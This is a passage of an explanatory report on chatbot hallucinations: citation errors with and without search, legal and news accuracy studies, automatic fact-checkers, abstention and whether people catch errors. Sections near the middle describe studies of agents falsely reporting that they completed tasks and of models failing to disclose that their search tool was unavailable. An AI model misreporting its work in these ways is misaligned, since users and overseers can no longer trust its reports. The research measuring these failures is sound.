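| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
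| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and lowered it by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Both models improved most on research and medicine. With search, the rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2-thinking in law and Opus 4.5 in programming, but chance could explain such small increases.

These rates are higher than the share of false statements, because a true claim with the wrong source also counts as a hallucination. The test is especially hard for models without search, which must cite sources from memory, so part of the drop from 60.0% to 30.2% reflects better citations rather than truer statements. The average also mixes claim-level rates from three fields with a response-level rate from programming, so it is more useful for comparing models than as an error rate.

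For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also counted reference failures and content-grounding failures separately. Many claims have both, since a paper that doesn't exist can't support a claim. The last row shows the overall rate minus the reference failure rate, which is the share of claims that cite a real paper that doesn't support them.

| Share of research claims, % | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
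|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference failure | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Content-grounding failure | 83.9 | 29.5 | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | 45.4 | 22.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 |

Search removed more than three-quarters of the reference failures for both GPT-5.2-thinking and Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2-thinking attached real papers to unsupported claims almost as often with search as without it. Opus 4.5 did so half as often.

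Checking only whether each reference exists would catch a smaller share of hallucinated research claims when the model uses web search. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the share falls from 37% without search to 12% with it, because most of the hallucinations that remain with search cite real papers. For Opus 4.5, it falls from 46% to 24%.

In one such error, a model cited the correct paper for SimpleQA but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Looking up the paper's title alone would not have revealed the mistake.

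Fan and colleagues suggest that file formats are part of the problem. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so a model may have seen only a paper's title and a short extract, not the details it describes. Claude cited encyclopaedias and similar sources much more often than GPT, which found more research papers. This probably explains some of the difference between them. Opus 4.5 may have done better partly by choosing sources it could read.

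A wrong citation can also persist through a conversation, because the model's earlier answers are part of the input for each new reply. Depending on the model and settings, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared in later answers. In programming, by contrast, error rates fell over the three turns as the questions became narrower.

The results with search cover only two models, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini's search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned.

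### Legal research tools

A company can also limit the search to documents it trusts. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which run Lexis and Westlaw, sell AI tools that search their own collections. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly beforehand, so that they couldn't pick only the ones that made the tools look bad. Some were bar exam problems, some asked about differences between courts or basic facts about cases, and some contained false premises. Lawyers and researchers graded the answers by hand.

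*What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (LLRX, 2026) reports that Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of legal questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4, which had no search tool, on 43%. An answer counted as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

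Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, so those two figures come closest to showing what search adds. The comparison is still rough, because Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to guess more. Westlaw's answers were also long, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make an error.

The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. It hallucinated on about one question in six, but 62% of its answers were incomplete. Nearly half of its other answers contained a hallucination, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw on the same basis. Searching a narrow collection seems to have made the tool answer less often without making its answers more reliable.

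Many of the errors came with real citations. Westlaw gave the opposite of the court's holding for several decisions. In another answer, it attributed the defendant's position to a court. Practical Law presented an abandoned legal test for abortion restrictions as current law and cited three articles, one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

The study's preprint, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), breaks the errors down by likely cause. An error can have more than one cause, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

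| Contributing cause, % of errors | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| Source did not apply, for example because another court had overruled it | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| Reasoning error | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI most. Most of Westlaw's errors had other causes, often a misreading of documents it had already found.

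Westlaw also seemed to leave out citations to overruled cases while keeping the statements that relied on them. For example, it gave an exception to one legal rule without a citation, in wording that appeared only in a Missouri decision that a higher court had since overruled. Omitting these citations makes the list look cleaner, but it removes the link that would have helped a lawyer discover that the case had been overruled.

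These results are more than two years old, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products have changed. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from the earlier study, and about a third of the legal claims that the two newer models made with search still failed. This suggests that the questions remain difficult, but it can't show whether Lexis or Westlaw has improved, because the rates count claims rather than whole answers and the models searched the open web.

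### News questions

The EBU and BBC study tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries asked each assistant the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy, at 20%. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity invented two quotations and altered a third.

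Better sourcing did not mean better accuracy. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, but all four had significant inaccuracies in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

The BBC's results over time support the same conclusion. In its first test, in December 2024, 25 of 362 answers contained no link to a specific source, compared with one of 237 in the 2025 test. The share of answers with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance with samples of this size. The share with a significant problem of any kind fell more clearly, from 51% to 37%. The first test used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which may have hidden some progress.

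The raters had a stake in the results because they were judging how the assistants had used their own employers' journalism. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU used a July 2026 event to call for enforceable accountability from AI companies. Asking the assistants to use one broadcaster's reporting may also have caused sourcing problems that an ordinary question would not. These problems would affect the 31% figure for sourcing more than the 20% figure for accuracy, since a factual error such as a wrong date doesn't depend on who rates it.

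Newer chatbots still make similar mistakes. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026 for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The answers were usually right, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test. But some chatbots changed their answers from day to day. In mid-September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

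One of Gemini's errors would be hard to notice even with a link to the official figures. When asked how many people had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, it answered 12,210. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from 14,526, the total up to 1 August. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August.

Search also works poorly when false claims appear online before anyone has corrected them. From February 2026, Full Fact asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was about to fact-check, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. One Gemini model answered that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Some chatbots gave the right answer after Full Fact published its article, often citing it. The 39 errors don't show how often chatbots get ordinary news questions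 wrong, because Full Fact asked about claims it had already chosen to fact-check.

### Trust, and citations that are easy to check

A survey reported in Reeves (2026), *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, found that trust in AI answers depends on the news brands they cite. But citing a respected publisher doesn't guarantee that the publisher made the claim, or meant it seriously. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini named the broadcaster as a source but relied on a satirical segment. Its link led to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer.

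Magesh and colleagues argue that an unsupported claim with a real citation can be more dangerous than an invented case. To detect the unsupported claim, a lawyer has to open the decision, understand it, check that it is still good law and compare it with the answer. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, so many users won't take even the first of these steps.

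Checking takes time even for people willing to do it. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students pick out and check claims in ten answers about research papers. This took around ten hours for a little over 120 claims, or about five minutes per claim. At that pace, an answer with 20 cited claims would take more than an hour and a half to check.

Readers can check a citation much faster when the link leads to the exact page and the answer quotes the sentence it relies on, because they can search the page for those words. Such a search would have exposed Perplexity's invented quotations in seconds. Showing the source's date also helps, since a reader who sees "2006" beside a claim about a current vaccine trial will probably be suspicious.

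A claim is harder to check when its source relies on another source. Gemini supported another claim about Musk by citing a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited an article in *Le Monde* that only subscribers could read. An answer should cite the original report where possible, preferably one the reader can open.

An accurate quotation can still mislead if it leaves out context. A lawyer could confirm that a quotation from a court decision appears on the cited page and still not know that the decision has been overruled. In such cases, the reader also needs to know how much authority the source has.

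### When the search tool is unavailable

Sometimes a model can't search because the tool has failed or somebody has turned it off. A user who expects an up-to-date answer then needs to know that the answer came from the model's memory.

In a test described in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gives a model a task that would normally need web search but makes the search tool unavailable. It then counts how often the model's final message fails to acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this about ten times as often as Astra.

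OpenAI later ran a slightly updated version of the test on two smaller models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna. These ratios show a clear improvement, but not how often the newer models still fail.

The rates in ChatGPT could be higher or lower than in the test. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception, so ChatGPT may do better. But the comparisons use maximum reasoning effort, while most ChatGPT use is at the lowest settings, so it could also do worse.

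The test also measures only whether the model reports the problem. A model can report that it couldn't search and then give an outdated figure from memory, though the user then has a reason to check it. A search tool can also work normally but find nothing useful, as it might for a village driving school's opening hours. A model that passes OpenAI's test could still guess the answer in that case.

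## How much do automatic fact-checks and abstention catch?

A chatbot's operator can run an automatic fact-check to stop a false answer after the model has written it, or have the system decline to answer when the model seems unsure. Both methods stop many errors but also hold back correct answers.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose a chatbot writes that Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won three Nobel Prizes. A typical checker works in four steps.

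1. A language model splits the sentence into single claims: Curie was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, and she won three Nobel Prizes.
2. The checker searches the web or a document collection for evidence on each claim.
3. A language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim. It should reject the number of prizes, since Curie won two.
4. The system corrects the false claim, marks it as doubtful or withholds it.

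Splitting text into single claims matters because true and false claims often share a sentence. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found both in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. They paid people about $4 per biography to check claims against Wikipedia, and scored each model by the average share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58%. Declined questions don't count towards the score, so a model can raise it by abstaining more.

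Min and colleagues then automated the process and estimated the human scores with an error below 2%. That error is for a model's average score, in which wrongly accepted claims can cancel out wrongly rejected ones. The method may be less reliable as a safeguard than this figure suggests, because a reader needs the right verdict on a particular claim.

SAFE, a checker from 2024, searches Google instead of Wikipedia. It runs five searches per claim, taking earlier results into account. Fan and colleagues point out that it reads only the short extracts in the search results. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several successors. VeriScore checks only statements that evidence could settle, VeriFact adds missing context to a claim before checking it, and FaStFact reduces unnecessary searches. The judge that Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard opens full web pages and PDFs and stops searching once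 it has enough evidence.

### How often the checkers are right

Fan and colleagues compared their judge with the two postgraduate students who had checked just over 120 claims from 10 answers by hand. On whether a source supported a claim, the full-text judge agreed with the students' consensus 87.9% of the time, and SAFE agreed 81.8% of the time. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

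The judges' percentages suggest that they were tested on about 100 claims, probably the ones on which the students agreed. If so, they weren't tested on the most disputable claims, and the full-text judge beat SAFE by only about six claims. Each percentage has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points either way from chance alone, and probably more because claims from the same answer tend to succeed or fail together. The sample is large enough to show that both judges usually agree with people about research papers, but too small to rank the judges reliably or predict their accuracy in other fields.

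In a separate check, one person reviewed the full-text judge's verdicts on 100 legal claims and agreed with 86% of the verdicts on whether a claim was supported. The reviewer saw the judge's verdicts first, which may have made agreement more likely.

Many disagreements were about how strict to be. The judge rejected one reference because it gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. SAFE rejected a true claim about particle physics because the extracts it read didn't contain the relevant passage.

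A larger audit found the same tendency to reject true claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had judged. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. VeriScore gives the same label to false claims and to true claims for which it finds no evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points.

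Long research reports are even harder to check. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 claims from such reports, including some with errors that the researchers had planted. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, summarises whole documents and then asks follow-up questions about details. The table compares it with SAFE and with GPT-Researcher, a general research agent. All three ran on GPT-4.1. The third column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

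| Checker | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims rejected | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | about 80% | 59% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | about 22% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | about 75% | 12% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | about 56% | 11% | $0.21 |

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a safeguard. GPT-Researcher is more accurate than SAFE but lets through nearly four-fifths of the unsupported claims. DeepFact-Eval's advantage over SAFE is that it rejects far fewer supported claims, though it also catches slightly fewer unsupported ones. Checking ten claims together lowers accuracy by 7 points, which Huang and colleagues consider a minor loss, but it raises the share of unsupported claims that get through from about 25% to 44%.

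With GPT-5, a stronger model, DeepFact-Eval's accuracy rose to 87.2%. Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. Specialists working alone correctly judged only 60.8% of the claims whose answers the researchers already knew. Huang and colleagues improved the labels by having the specialists review evidence from successive checkers.

Checking a report with 100 claims costs $116, at $1.16 a claim. That may be acceptable for a report a client is paying for, but not for a free chatbot.

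### Why many warnings are false alarms

A checker that judges most claims correctly can still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and a checker catches 80% of the false claims but also flags 5% of the true ones. It flags 40 false claims and about 48 true ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong, and it misses 10 false claims.

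If the system withholds every claim the checker flags, the error rate falls from 5% to 1.1%, but readers lose 48 true claims. If it only marks the flagged claims, someone has to look up all 88.

The same checker becomes less convincing as the chatbot improves.

| False claims per 1,000 | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Flags that are correct | False claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
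| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% | 40 |
| 50 | 40 | about 48 | 46% | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 14% | 2 |

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking had an error rate below the 1% in the last row. At 1%, about six in seven of this checker's warnings would be false alarms, and users might reasonably start to ignore them.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is also optimistic for some systems. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages and had Claude 4 Sonnet look for them using web search. It caught 80.6% of the errors but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the names, dates and other details they had not changed. If 50 of 1,000 claims were false, those rates would give about 190 flags, and only about one in five would be correct.

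### Checks that need no outside source

Searching takes time, and a single sentence can contain many claims. Some checks look for signs of uncertainty in the model instead.

The simplest is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A program that compares only the wording will treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is then

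SE = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all the groups. Farquhar and colleagues also have a version that weights answers by the probability the model gave them, but counting works about as well.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where an obscure novelist was born. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean Leeds, 0.80 if seven mean Leeds, two York and one Hull, and 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, if each names a different town. A system could withhold its answer when the entropy is above a threshold such as 0.5.

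Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on quiz, science and arithmetic questions with models from around 2023. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. It averaged 0.79, where a coin toss would score 0.5. Some false alarms came from how the method grouped answers. When one answer dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998, the method counted them as different and reported uncertainty.

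Semantic entropy doesn't work on every model. In *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), it and two other methods tended to rate right answers from four very small models as more doubtful than wrong ones. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) shows that the same prediction can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the test marks errors by character, word, name or sentence.

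Sampling ten answers also costs roughly ten times as much as writing one. A probe is much cheaper. It is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes, and in its simplest form it calculates

probability of error = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers representing the model's activity at one word, w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The operator needs access to the model's internals to build one, so a company that rents a closed model usually can't.

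Obeso and colleagues trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe scored 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. But the training labels came from a Claude-based system that missed a fifth of planted errors, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) explains that a probe can run before the model starts to answer. A warning that comes during the answer can be too late. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measured this delay in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its best detector took 11 to 13 tokens to react to the hallucinations it caught, and a simpler one took 31 at the same false-alarm rate. By then, a wrong drug dose can already be on the screen, unless the chatbot holds back each sentence until the check is complete.

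### Errors that a model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be for a repeated right answer. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that such methods detect consistency rather than correctness. In one of their examples, Llama3-8B-Instruct was asked how to treat a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. It chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy, over amoxicillin however they ordered the options, so asking again would only have made the mistake look more certain.

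*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well detection methods catch self-consistent errors in four models. An error counted as self-consistent if a model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, which is close to chance. Probes did better on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.69 to 0.86, but still scored lower than on varying errors.

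Larger models in this study made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. If that holds for current models, consistency checks will catch a smaller share of errors as models get larger.

Tan and colleagues raised the scores on self-consistent errors to between 0.79 and 0.93 by having a second, different model read the first model's answers and combining probes on both. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. The overlap was far smaller than in the multiple-choice tests, partly because Tan and colleagues used open questions and counted only errors that both models made every time.

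Checking against outside evidence can catch a repeated error, unless the evidence contains the same mistake. Ideally, an operator would therefore use consistency checks for guesses about obscure facts and outside evidence for common misconceptions, but they often can't tell in advance which kind of error a question will produce.

### Checks on working systems

The results so far come from test questions. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a small trial on a live system, which is rare. Every morning, a program checked the output of an AI agent system for plausible-looking failures. It raised no flags in 12 days, and people found no failures that it should have caught. The trial showed that the program could run without raising too many false alarms, but not whether it would catch a real failure. People had taken between 13 hours and 60 days to notice earlier failures, so even a daily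 check could shorten the delay.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector for false reports of success, in which an agent says it completed a task that it failed. When the detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false reports, and half of its flags were correct. A language model acting as judge found only 13% at the same flag rate and took thousands of times as long. The detector is useful for choosing which runs a person should review, but if it blocked runs automatically, it would stop one successful run for every false report it caught.

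### Declining to answer

An operator can also use a doubt score to decide when the system should abstain. Even a modest increase in abstention can remove many errors while losing few right answers. Amatya and colleagues put 1,000 SimpleQA questions to a small Llama model, which got 34 right and 154 wrong, and declined 812. After they trained it with a method called FLAME, it declined 39 more questions, giving 37 fewer wrong answers and two fewer right ones.

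Another method, FactGRPO, had the opposite effect. The model declined only 414 questions, got 52 right and got 534 wrong, which is 18 more right answers and 380 more wrong ones than the original model gave. Both methods aim to make models more factual, though Amatya and colleagues trained them with less computing power than their inventors did.

To set a threshold, an operator can test the system on a sample of its users' questions, have people grade the answers, and then sort the answers by doubt score. Suppose a company does this with 1,000 questions and gets these results.

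| Questions that the system answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 916 | 84 |
| The 900 least doubtful | 856 | 44 |
| The 700 least doubtful | 686 | 14 |

Declining the 100 most doubtful questions gives up 60 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. Declining the next 200 gives up 170 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones, so a wrong answer would have to do nearly six times as much harm as a right one does good. A shop answering questions about its stock might decline only the first 100, while a pharmacy answering questions about doses should probably decline more.

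The company has to repeat the test when the model or users' questions change. Farquhar and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one set of questions was worse at spotting errors on another, so an old threshold may let through more errors than the company expects.

Operators have reasons to resist a strict threshold. Users see every refusal but not the errors that refusals prevent. In the example with 88 flags, a system that withheld every flagged claim would withhold 48 true ones, which would annoy users and might lead some of them to switch to a chatbot that always answers. Tests that give no credit for abstaining add to the pressure to answer. Operators also bear much of the loss from a refusal, while users often bear the loss from a false answer unless a court makes the operator compensate them, as the tribunal did with Air Canada.

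Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a high doubt score to warn the user or trigger a search, rather than always refusing to answer. The system could then answer the 700 questions with the lowest doubt scores directly and run the slower, more expensive checks only on the other 300. *HalluScan* tested a similar system, which chose a cheaper or more expensive check for each question. This cut the cost of checking by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of quality. Such a system still lets through any wrong answer the model gives confidently, because a low doubt score exempts it from the closer check.

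## Do people catch the errors that reach them?

When every automatic check misses an error, the person who asked the question may be the last one who can catch it. People miss many of these errors, especially when the answer comes with a fluent explanation or a source that seems to support it.

### Confident wording and long answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans estimated how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o. The 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one about 60% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for a right answer than a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time, so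 they contained information about reliability that the models' wording didn't convey.

The other 179 people read explanations that varied in confidence and length. They trusted an answer more when it began "I am sure" than when it began "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

People judged the model's answers more accurately when the wording matched its internal confidence, but they didn't choose better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to correct a doubtful answer without looking it up.

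*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 Americans each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

| What came with Theta's wrong answer | Participants who still answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Explanation only | 17% |
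| Neither | 22% |
| Explanation and sources | 23% |
| Sources only | 32% |

The percentages are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot, so the differences between conditions are more informative. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong, while sources helped them reject wrong answers.

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that put the share at about half. People answered correctly 30% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 17% when it was consistent. More coherent explanations may therefore make a model's remaining errors harder to catch.

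### How often people open the sources

Of the 308 participants who used Theta, 189 never clicked on a source link, while 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. They also spent about twice as long on each question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. The people who clicked may already have been more careful, so the sources may not explain all of the difference in accuracy. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but people who opened them still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time when Theta was wrong.

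People seem to click even less in everyday searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that the difference between pages with and without summaries remained after allowing for the type of query, though browsing records can't show that the summaries caused it. Many of these searches were probably trivial, so the 1% doesn't measure how often people check an answer that matters to them.

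Chatbot users click somewhat more often. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates of any system: users clicked on references about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22%. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate. In the survey that Reeves reported, one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, but this may include people who do so only once a month.

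### Do warnings help?

ChatGPT's standard warning made almost no difference in a trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, 2026). They had 186 medical students diagnose three ambiguous cases, then showed them an argument for the other diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

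This trial is weaker evidence against warnings than the title suggests. The students already distrusted the advice, so a warning could hardly make them follow it less. Both diagnoses fitted each case, so the trial couldn't measure whether the warning helped students reject false advice. It was also small enough that chance could have hidden a moderate effect in either direction.

A disclaimer helped on one of the two tasks in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). Researchers gave 400 people good or bad advice from GPT-4o on logic questions from a law school admission test. People rejected bad advice 56% of the time when they saw a disclaimer, compared with 44% when they didn't. The disclaimer didn't make them reject more good advice. On the second task, estimating the number of objects in a picture, it did not clearly improve their use of advice. Each participant received only four pieces of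 advice, and people who see the same disclaimer every day may stop noticing it.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the research and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They recommend measuring separately whether users doubt an answer, check it, and rely on it. A user can doubt an answer and use it anyway. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising than general warnings, though few researchers have tested them. By that logic, a shop's chatbot that often gets delivery dates wrong should tell customers so, instead of saying that it may make mistakes.

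### Medical advice for lay people

The largest of these experiments tested whether chatbots help people decide when to see a doctor. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home.

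When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group was better than the people using models at naming conditions and about as good at choosing an action.

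In 16 of 30 sampled chats, the user left important details out of the first message. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but users left about half of these conditions out of their final answers. Users were also poor at picking out the best suggestions. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those on the users' final lists.

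Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could see the other's answer, and someone who doesn't know what a brain haemorrhage feels like has no obvious reason to doubt the advice to lie down.

Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a 2026 study cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026) found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and recommended too much care for 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. In a 2026 poll cited in the same paper, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional, and they would find it hard to notice bad advice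 about that decision.

### Automation bias in professionals

Professionals are prone to automation bias even though they know more and checking is often part of their job. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and researchers first described it in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains one way to measure it, by counting how often a person abandons a correct judgement for the machine's wrong one.

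Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which may have made the radiologists less vigilant.

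A trial in Pakistan in 2025 found the same problem with a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Both groups had access to GPT-4o, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

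Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive to experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin diseases, first unaided and then with CORA, an assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. CORA raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 answers, it led them to correct 110 wrong ones and abandon 23 right ones.

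The physicians also judged whether each source supported CORA's answer. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and some wrong answers may have been more plausible for other reasons, which could have affected both how physicians judged the sources and whether they kept their answers. Still, asking reviewers to look at the sources isn't enough if they misread them.

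*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier given notes from real consultations could not reliably tell which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment. This result is more reassuring, because it means the doctors probably weren't copying the assessment wholesale, but the comparison did not measure whether they would have noticed an error in it.

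### Two reviews that failed

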